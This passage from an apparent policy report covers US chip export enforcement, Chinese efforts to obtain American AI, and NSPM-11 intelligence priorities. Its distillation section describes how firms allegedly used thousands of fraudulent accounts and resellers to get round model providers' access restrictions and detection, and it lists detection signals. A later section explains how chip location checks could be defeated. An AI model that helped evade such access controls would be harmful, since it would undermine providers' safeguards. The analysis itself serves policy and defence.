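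The approvals suggest that different parts of the government were working from different assessments. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. The department added some approved buyers to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) says that Nvidia asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some sales, though being named in an application is not evidence of smuggling.

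Once officials identify a front company, BIS can put it on the Entity List, which requires sellers to get a licence before dealing with it. Investigators can sometimes find the people behind a front without secret intelligence. Fortune Global's registered owner was a private individual, but The Wire China linked it to Shengda, a Shenzhen logistics firm. It found that Fortune Global's website had been set up with a Shengda email address and that a supplier had called the company a Shengda subsidiary in its filings. After reporters contacted Shengda, the website disappeared. Front companies cost little to set up, so a list of their names goes out of date quickly, but the people and bank accounts behind them are harder to replace.

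A CBS investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). The November rule's exemption for American buyers could allow this trade if BIS looks only at where a company is headquartered and not at who owns it.

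BIS can also ask to see chips after delivery, but it can visit only a small share of buyers and needs the host government's cooperation. Intelligence can help it choose which buyers to visit. For example, a Malaysian company that had bought 5,000 H100s but occupied a building without the cooling to run them would be a good candidate. Inspectors then have to check serial numbers, which can be slow, because correctly labeled boxes are weak evidence that the chips are there. One of the American prosecutions involved an inspection covering 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

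### Why secret evidence is hard to use

A defendant in an American criminal trial can see the evidence against him, and prosecutors must also hand over material that would help him. If the case depends on an intercepted call, they may have to reveal that an intelligence agency can listen to that phone. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets a judge approve an unclassified summary instead, but only if the defendant could defend himself about as well with the summary as with the classified material. Otherwise the government may have to either disclose the material or drop the charge.

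Investigators therefore prefer to use a secret report as a lead and then collect new evidence they can show a jury. In Gatekeeper they had group chats, bank transfers, surveillance video and a ransom payment. The complaint against Gong says only that agents "received information" about the New Jersey warehouse. The source could have been a warehouse worker or an intercept, though Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a person who came forward "out of the goodness of their heart".

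BIS needs less proof to put a company on the Entity List than a prosecutor needs for a conviction. It can also tell a seller by letter that a particular sale requires a licence, without publishing its reasons. But the letter shows the seller which customer the government is interested in, and if the seller suddenly cancels the order, the customer will probably guess why.

Telling the seller more is riskier. Chip and server companies have staff in many countries, few of whom have security clearances, and the Taiwanese charges suggest that a warning could reach someone involved in the scheme. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill that the committee sent to the full Senate in May, contains a partial model in Section 701, which would have the National Security Agency prepare summaries that omit sources and methods and share them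 with cleared industry staff. However, the programme is for frontier AI developers, whose systems foreign hackers and spies try to exploit, not chip sellers.

### How many chips leak

Grunewald and Tim Fist published the best-known estimate of chip smuggling in June 2025 through the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They started from public evidence, such as press reports of particular smugglers and deals, then used their own judgement to account for unreported smuggling. The range is so wide because the estimate depends more on that judgement than on the public evidence. Smuggling would be a nuisance at the low end of the range, but at the high end, one year's smuggled chips would provide computing power comparable to all that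 ChinaTalk thinks China has imported legally.

Later estimates make the bottom of the range look unlikely. ChinaTalk's total for China leaves roughly 400,000 H100-equivalents for smuggled chips, accumulated over several years. Juniewicz found a mismatch of about $3 billion over two years between Chinese and Malaysian trade records. At Hsu's price, that amount would buy about 130,000 chips, or fewer if they came inside complete servers. The mismatch covers only one transit country, though smuggling may not explain all of it.

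Prosecutions provide a third kind of evidence. The three American cases in the table add up to about $3 billion. If the allegations in the Super Micro case are right, that scheme alone moved tens of thousands of chips, though not necessarily all in one year. That is several times the lower limit of the CNAS estimate for 2024. Some of the goods in these cases never reached China, and prosecutors have not proved all the charges. But investigators have presumably not found every smuggler, so the total is more likely too low than too high.

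Prosecutions may rise because investigators are looking harder, even if smuggling is not increasing. Permission to buy H200s should reduce demand for smuggled ones, but Nvidia's decision to stop shipping them could revive that demand. Smugglers also have reason to switch to Blackwells, which are much faster and still illegal to sell to China. The number of smuggled chips could therefore fall while their total computing power rises.

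### Did DeepSeek train on barred chips?

In June 2025 a senior US State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large volumes of Nvidia H100 chips, which were then illegal to sell to China, and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get more. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Early in 2026 another unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek may have trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

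DeepSeek's published figures are consistent with training V3 on H800s alone, which supports Nvidia's answer to the first accusation. But the figures do not rule out that DeepSeek used H100s for other work. Nvidia can also review only its own sales and support records, which a smuggler would have tried to avoid appearing in.

The Blackwell accusation is harder to judge. DeepSeek has not said which chips it used for V4, which is consistent with smuggling, but also with a wish to protect suppliers or to avoid embarrassing a government that wants developers to buy Huawei's chips. The official spoke before DeepSeek released V4 in April, so an agency may have had a source close to the company. The official may also have been repeating a December 2025 press report that smugglers had set up data centres in Southeast Asia, passed inspection, and then taken them apart and shipped the chips to China.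 Nvidia called that story far-fetched and said it had seen no evidence for it.

Proof that DeepSeek used Blackwells would not show that anyone had smuggled them. The company could have rented them in Malaysia, for example, which American rules generally allowed at the time. In its November rule, BIS made assertions about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal, but Morrison Foerster considers those assertions contestable. To show smuggling, officials would need evidence that the chips were in China, such as serial numbers, shipping papers or photographs, and they have published none. They may be withholding such evidence to protect its source, but outsiders can't assume that it exists. On the public record, the Blackwell claim is plausible but unproven, and the H100 claim is weaker as an explanation of how DeepSeek built V3.

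### What BIS lacks

BIS has few people to watch a worldwide trade. Grunewald and Fist reported in 2025 that a single BIS officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, the region where many of the alleged routes run. Employees have been leaving steadily since the start of 2025, The Wire China reports, and the Trump administration forced out two officials who worked on limiting China's technological progress. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, not BIS.

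BIS is not an American intelligence agency. It can ask the agencies for information but doesn't decide what they collect, so chip smuggling has to compete for their attention with targets such as the Chinese navy. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) puts the 2027 request for the national intelligence programme at $81.9 billion, whereas BIS had a budget of about $191 million in 2025. The bill would create a counterintelligence office at the Commerce Department, but the office's main job would probably be to protect the department from spies, not to find smugglers.

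### Chip location checks

Some proposals would make chips report where they are, which would reduce the need for inspectors. In the simplest version, a trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so:

*maximum distance in kilometres = round-trip time in milliseconds × 100*

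If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. A reply after 60 milliseconds shows very little about the chip's location, because it could be in Shenzhen or on a slow connection in Johor. The check can therefore show that a chip is outside mainland China but not that it is inside, and its main use would be to help inspectors decide which chips to look for.

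A smuggler could defeat the check by extracting the secret key. Keeping the chips offline would also avoid it, though the missing replies would be suspicious. The method would probably have helped in Gatekeeper, where a Houston company claimed that chips bound for Asia had an American user. But it would have worked only after the chips were switched on, and by then many would have been in China. It also can't show who is using a chip, so it can't detect Chinese companies that rent machines in Malaysia.

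Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make location checks compulsory. Nvidia announced that December that it had built optional location software for customers, but smugglers would be unlikely to install it. Chinese buyers may also avoid chips that report to an American company. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20 chip, which Nvidia said did not exist.

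### Bringing in the intelligence agencies

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location checks and a joint effort by the Commerce Department and intelligence officials to enforce chip controls worldwide. Commerce and intelligence officials would monitor where chips were being diverted and use the results to increase inspections, especially in countries without a BIS officer. This addresses the right weakness by combining BIS's legal powers with the intelligence agencies' ability to collect information, but BIS would still need people to carry out the inspections.

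Rewards for informants might be cheaper. Grunewald supports a bill that would encourage people to report export violations, and he suggests giving informants a share of the penalties. Gatekeeper is a good argument for this, because an insider's tip can also lead investigators to evidence they can use in court.

Section 709 of the Senate bill would require the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) to send the president and the congressional intelligence committees a written analysis of the risks at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed an export of AI technology or the United States joined an AI agreement with a foreign government. The section covers advanced AI chips, chipmaking equipment and the weights of American models. If BIS later relaxed its chip limits, the requirement would still apply to chips that the older limits covered, as long as exporting them still required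 a licence.

The bill lists ten things to assess, including the recipient country's own export controls, its companies' ties to China and Russia, any suspected transfers to those countries, and the likely military uses. Analysts would also have to say whether American agencies and companies could detect leaks in "near real-time", and how the agencies would check that the buyer kept to the licence conditions. Those two questions may be the most useful, because an honest answer would often be that nobody could tell. The question of whether the sale would reinforce American "dominance" in AI is less suitable, since analysts would have to judge a policy that the president has already chosen.

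The workload could be a serious problem. The section has no minimum size, so it would require a comprehensive analysis for a licence covering a few servers as well as for one covering 150,000 chips. The November rule adds to the workload by requiring licences for five more countries. Analysts might copy most of one assessment into the next, and legitimate buyers in Malaysia would wait at least three months. A threshold based on computing power, or one assessment per country with updates for unusual buyers, would preserve most of the benefit.

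If the section had been law when President Trump announced the H200 decision on 8 December 2025, and the DNI had delivered an analysis the same day, BIS could not have issued the first licence before 8 March. However, the section would not have let the DNI stop the sales, and the president could have approved them despite a damning assessment.

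## How China follows and acquires American AI

China wants the American AI industry's chips and also wants to know how American companies build and train their models. It learns much of this legally, through state institutes that have collected foreign research since the 1950s. The evidence for covert methods is uneven. An American jury has convicted one Google engineer of stealing AI secrets, American companies have accused Chinese rivals of copying their models, and former officials suspect much more.

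### A national service for reading foreign science

The Chinese Academy of Sciences set up an institute for scientific information in 1956, when China had few scientists and lacked the resources to repeat work others had already done. It became the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China (ISTIC), which now belongs to the science ministry. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) trace the legal basis of the wider system to statutes from 1958 and write that the system helped China develop nuclear and other strategic weapons.

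The central government directs the system, but many organisations do the work. The armed forces have had their own information centre since 1959, and ministries and provinces run others. Staff follow a field through papers, patents and conferences, then translate and summarise what they find for a particular customer. ISTIC reports to the ministry that helps decide which research to fund. A provincial institute answers questions from local officials and companies. A laboratory may need only a patent search or a translated paper before it starts an experiment. Hannas and Chang found that the system emphasises measuring its work and staying in touch with its customers.

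They put its workforce at about 100,000 collectors, analysts and field operatives. But the Chinese word *qingbao* means both intelligence and information, so the figure probably includes many people whom Americans would call librarians or research analysts. Hannas told Bloomberg, in remarks that CSET reprinted, that gathering open material is arguably the "most benign" part of China's effort to obtain foreign science.

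American agencies mostly use open sources to support secret reporting, whereas Chinese analysts turn to open sources first. A 1991 manual by two Chinese specialists, Huo Zhongwen and Wang Zongxiao, claimed that open material could meet at least 80% of the need for defence science intelligence. Hannas and Chang want Washington to create its own national centre for analysing foreign science, and cite the Chinese system as proof that one can work. They make a good case that the system is large and professional, but its forecasts are harder to judge without a comparison like the one historians have made for the CIA's Cold War estimates.

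The system also depends on what foreigners publish. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the design used in today's language models, in a public paper. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, its training method and the computing power used to train it. Chinese readers can still learn a great deal from university research, but the leading American companies now keep much of what they know about training secret.

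### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centres. In May 2022 he began copying internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading them to his personal cloud account. Over about a year he transferred 1,255 documents, or some 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* puts the figure at more than 2,000 pages, which seems to cover only those containing trade secrets. The secrets concerned Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer, not the weights of any model.

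In June 2022 Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and by early 2023 he was setting up his own company in China, Zhisuan. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. According to the indictment, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office so that he seemed to be at work while he was in China. In late 2023 he applied to a Shanghai talent plan, a government scheme to attract people with useful skills. That December, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

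Prosecutors charged him with seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. His lawyers argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets and that being a bad employee is not a crime, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026.

The espionage convictions lasted seven months. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors have to show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Courthouse News reported that the judge, Vince Chhabria, had ruled earlier in the case that they do not have to show that the government ordered it. But Ding finished uploading in April 2023, and the evidence that he hoped to work with state-controlled bodies dated from that autumn. Prosecutors argued that his December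 download was part of the same crime, but Chhabria said they had not made that argument to the jury.

On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of espionage but upheld the theft convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He wrote that the evidence merely suggested Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports that Ding received a year less a day in prison and had to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. In October the American government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026). Ding is appealing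 his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The case proves that an engineer could copy Google's files for about a year, but not that Chinese intelligence was involved. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told a House committee in April that an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers had set off the thefts (Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*). The prosecutors' announcement of the verdict mentions no such encounter, and Chhabria wrote that the trial had produced no sign that Ding's Chinese colleagues had government ties, MLex reported. Beijing can still encourage theft without directing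 it, because a talent plan rewards people for bringing expertise to China, and some applicants will be tempted to steal it.

### Are the laboratories already penetrated?

On 21 July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology. Frank Cilluffo, who had worked on homeland security under George W. Bush, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier model companies. H. R. McMaster, a national security adviser in President Trump's first term, said that counterterrorism work after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese spies in American firms. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, expected AI to change how agencies detect human spies. Seth Jones, once an official at US Special Operations Command, warned that many US states were poorly equipped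 to deal with Chinese spying.

None of the experts described a new theft from an AI laboratory, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). They explained where spies would have reason to look, which is a good reason to protect the companies but not evidence that anyone has got in. By then the White House had told national security agencies to help protect American AI, but without a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one it had ordered for quantum research. At a later hearing, David Feith of the Hudson Institute compared the laboratories with the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies had penetrated despite its isolation in the desert. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, he wrote that the staff of AI companies travel, change jobs and work with contractors.

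The company Gladstone AI went much further in April 2025, concluding that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier laboratory. The Washington Times reported that the company had interviewed laboratory staff, intelligence officers, hackers and others. Mahmood told Congress that insiders believe foreign states regularly steal model weights, but he cited the Gladstone report, so his testimony does not corroborate it.

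The publicly known incidents are less dramatic. OpenAI reported in 2024 that a Chinese group had sent its employees malicious emails, but said its defences had kept them out of work inboxes. The New York Times reported that a hacker had got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum in early 2023, but that the company believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Neither incident involved stolen weights. A careful spy would leave little trace, and a company that found evidence of spying might not disclose it. But if China regularly obtained American weights, it would be hard to explain why Chinese models stay months behind, unless Chinese intelligence was keeping the weights from developers. It is reasonable to assume that China has penetrated some American laboratories, but the claim that it has penetrated all of them rests on interviews that outsiders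 cannot check.

Mahmood also pointed out that about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions earned their first degree in China, and that Chinese law requires citizens to help state intelligence. The law gives Beijing a means of pressure, but does not show how often Beijing uses it. Suspecting all these researchers would not help a company find one who is stealing. Ding's undisclosed second job, his uploads and his borrowed badge were far better indicators.

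### Copying a model by asking it questions

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without a spy inside the company by asking the model large numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. In February 2026 OpenAI told the House China committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to distill its models, Just Security reported. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave figures for alleged distillation by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In June Anthropic also accused Alibaba, in a letter seen by Reuters.

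| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts | Evidence Anthropic gave for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | part of about 24,000 | Account data traced to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | part of about 24,000 | Account data matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | part of about 24,000 | Account data, and timing that fitted its product plans |
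| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | – |

During the alleged Alibaba campaign, from 22 April to 5 June, each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy programmer might send. Coordination between accounts is easier to spot than volume. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic saw accounts that shared payment methods and synchronised their requests. Commercial resellers make coordination harder to notice by mixing such requests with those of unrelated customers.

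Distillation on this scale cannot replace the main stage of training. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the four campaigns together would have yielded about 45 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on more than 300 times as many. But a small amount of good data can make a large difference later, when a developer teaches a model to reason or use tools. DeepSeek showed this in January 2025, when it used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1, to improve the reasoning of much smaller models.

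Mahmood sees the steady gap between Chinese and American models as a sign of distillation, because independent developers would be unlikely to stay the same distance behind. But published papers, hiring and later access to similar chips could also keep the gap fairly steady, and he concedes that the effect of distillation is hard to estimate. Distilled data may raise a model's test scores, but it does not explain the efficient design that made V3 cheap to train.

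On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, according to MeriTalk. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026) reports that they also judged that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, which is a much weaker claim than that it ordered them.

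The companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied publicly when TechInformed covered Anthropic's accusations, Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June, and none of the six immediately answered Bloomberg in September. DeepSeek had said more in 2025, when *Nature* was reviewing its R1 paper. It denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the underlying model might have absorbed some of their output from the web. That output could also explain why V3 often called itself ChatGPT, which Mahmood treats as evidence of large-scale distillation.

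Chinese officials have been more forthcoming. In April, after a White House memo accused mainly Chinese groups of "industrial-scale" distillation, the Chinese embassy called the charge "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In July, a White House official accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model to build Kimi K3, according to Prothom Alo's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*. China's Ministry of Commerce replied in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the accusations lacked evidence and ignored how soon Chinese models appear after American ones. If the ministry meant that there is too little time to copy, the argument is weak. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

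Outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's logs, so the exact numbers come only from the company. Anthropic also competes with the firms it accuses and has argued that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, which it supports. But its accusations are specific enough for other companies and government agencies to check against their own records, and it says that in some cases other companies saw the same actors. Some large-scale distillation by Chinese firms is therefore very likely.

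Querying a rival's model also gives the rival information. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so Anthropic could see which skills MiniMax wanted and could watch the work up to the launch. Records of these queries would be useful to an American intelligence agency trying to learn about an unreleased Chinese model.

### Espionage, breach of contract or ordinary practice

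Breach of contract is the easiest charge to support. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the accounts were fraudulent and broke its terms of service. Using false identities may also be fraud, though Fortune (2026) described a dispute over the line between fraud and standard industry practice. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation.

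Espionage is harder to prove. Ding took documents that Google kept secret, but any paying customer can get a model's answers. The charge would be stronger if the company had hidden the material, as with the reasoning traces that Anthropic says Moonshot tried to reconstruct. Prosecutors would still have to prove intent to benefit the Chinese state, which they could not do in Ding's case.

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the three American agencies acknowledged that the method is legitimate, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. China's commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models too. That may well be true, but DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly allows distillation, so the comparison leaves out permission. Critics have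 a better case that American developers apply a double standard when it comes to training data, since they have used a great deal of other people's writing without asking. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books.

On the public evidence, the campaigns look like deliberate breaches of contract by deception. Calling them espionage would require evidence that Chinese officials directed them or that the companies were working for the state. The label affects the response. In April the White House promised to share information with American developers and help them coordinate. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that this plan would worry Chinese laboratories. By July the treasury secretary was threatening sanctions.

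### Which side is more open?

Chinese laboratories generally publish more about their models and training methods than American laboratories do, though they are commonly seen as leaking less and working in a closed political system. DeepSeek published V3's weights, its training hours and the names of its staff, and DW reports that Chinese companies have favoured open models. But the difference is shrinking, since DeepSeek did not name the chips behind V4 and Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max. Hoover Institution's *China Refocuses Its Science and Technology Ecosystem* lists "greater secrecy and obfuscation" among the changes in Chinese science more generally. For data centres, however, American permits and company announcements reveal much more than their Chinese equivalents.

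It is less clear that American laboratories leak more than Chinese ones. They are exposed because they hire from around the world and sell access to their best models. But American leaks tend to become public through indictments, hearings and company statements, while a Chinese company has less reason to publicise a leak and an American agency that exploited one would keep quiet. A company that publishes its weights also has less left to steal. Chinese laboratories do leak, however. Someone circulated a transcript of DeepSeek's founder discussing its computing infrastructure, and in January 2025 security researchers found a DeepSeek database of chat records open to anyone on the internet.

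The evidence for a closed political system is much stronger. In 2023 Chinese authorities raided Capvision, which connects clients with industry experts, and the local operations of two American firms, Mintz Group and Bain. CNA describes the raids as part of a campaign to keep sensitive corporate data in China. Because of the raids and the travel limits on AI staff, a foreign analyst can read DeepSeek's papers but may struggle to find anyone in China who will explain them. Chinese analysts can follow American plans through congressional hearings and published rules, but they need insiders, hackers or distillation to learn much about how the best American models work. American analysts can download many Chinese models but rely more on secret sources to learn what Beijing intends to do with them.

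Washington could protect more of its secrets by closing its research to foreigners, but it would also lose intelligence. The Quincy Institute warns that if China becomes the centre of international scientific collaboration, Americans will see less new research. It recommends keeping fundamental research open, with narrow safeguards around sensitive technologies. Checking what engineers upload from their work laptops would fit that approach, and it might have stopped Ding without excluding foreign scientists.

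## The June 2026 American order to collect on foreign AI, and the agencies involved

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum mostly about getting AI to American soldiers and intelligence officers faster. Section 4(e), which is two sentences long, directs the DNI to prioritise collecting and analysing intelligence on other countries' AI, and the Secretary of State to plan how to share the findings with allies.

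### What section 4(e) asks for

The White House wants intelligence on foreign AI technology at every level of the "stack", on what foreigners use AI for, and on their AI policies. Its definition of the stack includes cloud services and software for particular industries, so an analyst could cite it to justify studying Huawei's data centres or a hospital's diagnostic program.

The only limit is that the subject must "pose a threat to United States national security, economic security, and strategic competitiveness". It is unclear whether this limit applies to the whole list or only to foreign policies. The memorandum does not mention China, and "foreign" includes friendly countries. A European law that made American models harder to sell could count as a threat to competitiveness, and the State Department might then have to exclude the Europeans when it shared the findings.

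A priority takes effect mainly through the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, a ranking of subjects that agencies use when they assign satellites, agents and analysts. The ranking is classified, so outsiders can't see where AI now stands. Section 4(e) sets no deadline, although other parts of the memorandum gave agencies 90 or 120 days, which ran out on 3 September and 3 October. The section also creates no centre, requires no report and provides no public budget. A classified annex, due by 3 September, may have filled some of these gaps.

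The Senate Intelligence Committee gave a fuller instruction on a different subject in August 2026, when it directed the DNI to report on how well the agencies follow China's plans for the space between the Earth and the Moon. The report must assess current collection, propose improvements in staff and equipment, and give the cost for each of the next five years. A similar report on AI would show whether section 4(e) had changed anything.

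### How it differs from the plans of 2024 and 2025

NSPM-11 replaced the Biden White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. NSM-25 also called for a change in intelligence priorities, but its public text dealt with foreign spying on American AI and chip companies. It gave officials 90 days to review the priorities, a deadline that fell two days after President Biden left office. It also required the main agencies to report on what they had done every year for at least five years, a requirement that NSPM-11 lacks.

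The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 came closer to the new order. It recommended that agencies collect and distribute intelligence on "foreign frontier AI projects" that might affect national security, according to the copy in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

| | NSM-25, October 2024 | Action Plan, July 2025 | NSPM-11, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Foreign intelligence threats to American AI | Foreign frontier AI projects | Foreign AI technology, uses and policies |
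| Who acts | National Security Council staff and the DNI's office | Intelligence agencies, Energy Department, CAISI, National Security Council, White House science office | DNI and intelligence agencies, with the State Department for allies |
| Deadline | 90 days | None | None |
| Status | Rescinded | Recommendation | Presidential order in force |

Two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, assessed the new memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, found more continuity than change from NSM-25. That seems right for most of the memorandum but not for section 4(e). The public instruction in NSM-25 was to protect American secrets, and section 4(e) adds learning about foreign ones. The change may be smaller in practice, because NSM-25 also had a classified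 annex that dealt with adversaries' use of AI.

The Action Plan's wording is better for setting priorities, because few foreign projects are at the frontier and an agency could list them. The plan also recommended regular comparisons of how far American, rival and hostile security services had adopted AI. These comparisons could matter as much as model scores, since an army may gain more from using a weaker model well than from barely using a better one.

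NSPM-11 is not addressed to the Commerce Secretary, although the Action Plan included the Commerce Department, which runs both CAISI and the chip export controls. NSM-25 was addressed to Commerce and made CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, the government's main contact for testing frontier models. Commerce can still work with the intelligence agencies, but section 4(e) of NSPM-11 gives it no part in deciding what they collect.

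### Who does what

The United States has 18 intelligence agencies and offices. Public documents describe their general roles but contain little about their work on foreign AI, so the last column of this table is an inference.

| Body | Public role | Likely contribution on foreign AI |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | Recruits human sources and analyses intelligence; set up separate centres for China and for technology in 2021 | Plans and intentions of developers and officials |
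| National Security Agency (NSA) | Intercepts communications; its AI Security Center helps protect American AI | Internal messages, and signs of theft or distillation |
| National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Analyses satellite images | Data centres and chip factories |
| Energy Department's intelligence office | Draws on scientists at the national laboratories | Technical judgement about chips and large computers |
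| CAISI | Tests models, but is not an intelligence agency | Abilities of released models |
| DNI's office | Sets priorities and coordinates the agencies | A joint assessment |

No public document says which agency leads. The CIA's China and technology centres both have a claim to the subject, and the DNI's office has had a manager for economic security and emerging technology to coordinate such work. Sharing responsibility means imagery analysts and model testers can catch each other's mistakes. But someone still has to combine a count of chips, a benchmark result and a human agent's report into one judgement, and that job falls most naturally to the DNI's office.

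That office has been shrinking. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, announced plans to cut its staff by more than 40%. She also closed its Strategic Futures Group, which had written long-range forecasts. Congress then abolished its Office of Engagement, which was meant to manage contacts with companies, universities and other outsiders. The Senate's intelligence bill for 2027 would repeal the legal basis for the National Intelligence Management Council, which brings together managers like the one for emerging technology. A director could keep the managers anyway. It is unclear how much of the emerging-technology office remains.

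The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that the CIA planned to shed about 1,200 posts over several years, but did not report how many were in its China or technology centres. The Senate bill's sections on the CIA cover drones, site security and a technical correction, and would not change either centre.

The government is strengthening the NSA, which protects American AI, while cutting the office it has told to assess foreign AI. NSPM-11 makes the NSA's AI Security Center the channel for partnerships with companies that want help protecting their models. The Senate bill would also let the NSA's director evaluate intelligence related to national security, so the agency could do more than collect signals and pass them on.

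### The intelligence act of 2026 and the bills for 2027

Congress passes an intelligence authorization act most years to approve spending and give the agencies instructions. The 2026 act became law as part of U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Its headings include a strategy for sharing intelligence on emerging technologies, a mission manager for China, a ban on using DeepSeek on intelligence systems, and a National Intelligence Estimate on Chinese biotechnology. These estimates are the agencies' most authoritative joint judgements. There is no heading for an estimate on Chinese AI. The president could order one himself, and may have done so in secret.

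The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill for 2027 was awaiting debate by the full Senate when the committee published its report on 5 August 2026. Eleven of the bill's sections deal with AI, but most concern the agencies' own use of AI or the security of American systems. For example, they would require labels on AI output used in choosing targets, and research into whether AI might cause a conflict to escalate by accident. Only section 709, on chip exports, would require regular assessments tied to foreign countries' AI.

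The House Intelligence Committee approved its own bill on 20 July. It would greatly increase funding for the agencies' use of frontier models, appoint a chief AI officer to coordinate them, and expand the NSA's AI Security Center. It also has several measures on open-source intelligence, including one to make it part of how agencies decide what to collect. The House and Senate still have to agree on a single text. If they do not pass one before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, both bills will lapse.

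Neither committee has publicly proposed a centre for foreign AI. The DNI can set one up without a new law, but the next director could then easily close it.

### The DNI's second job

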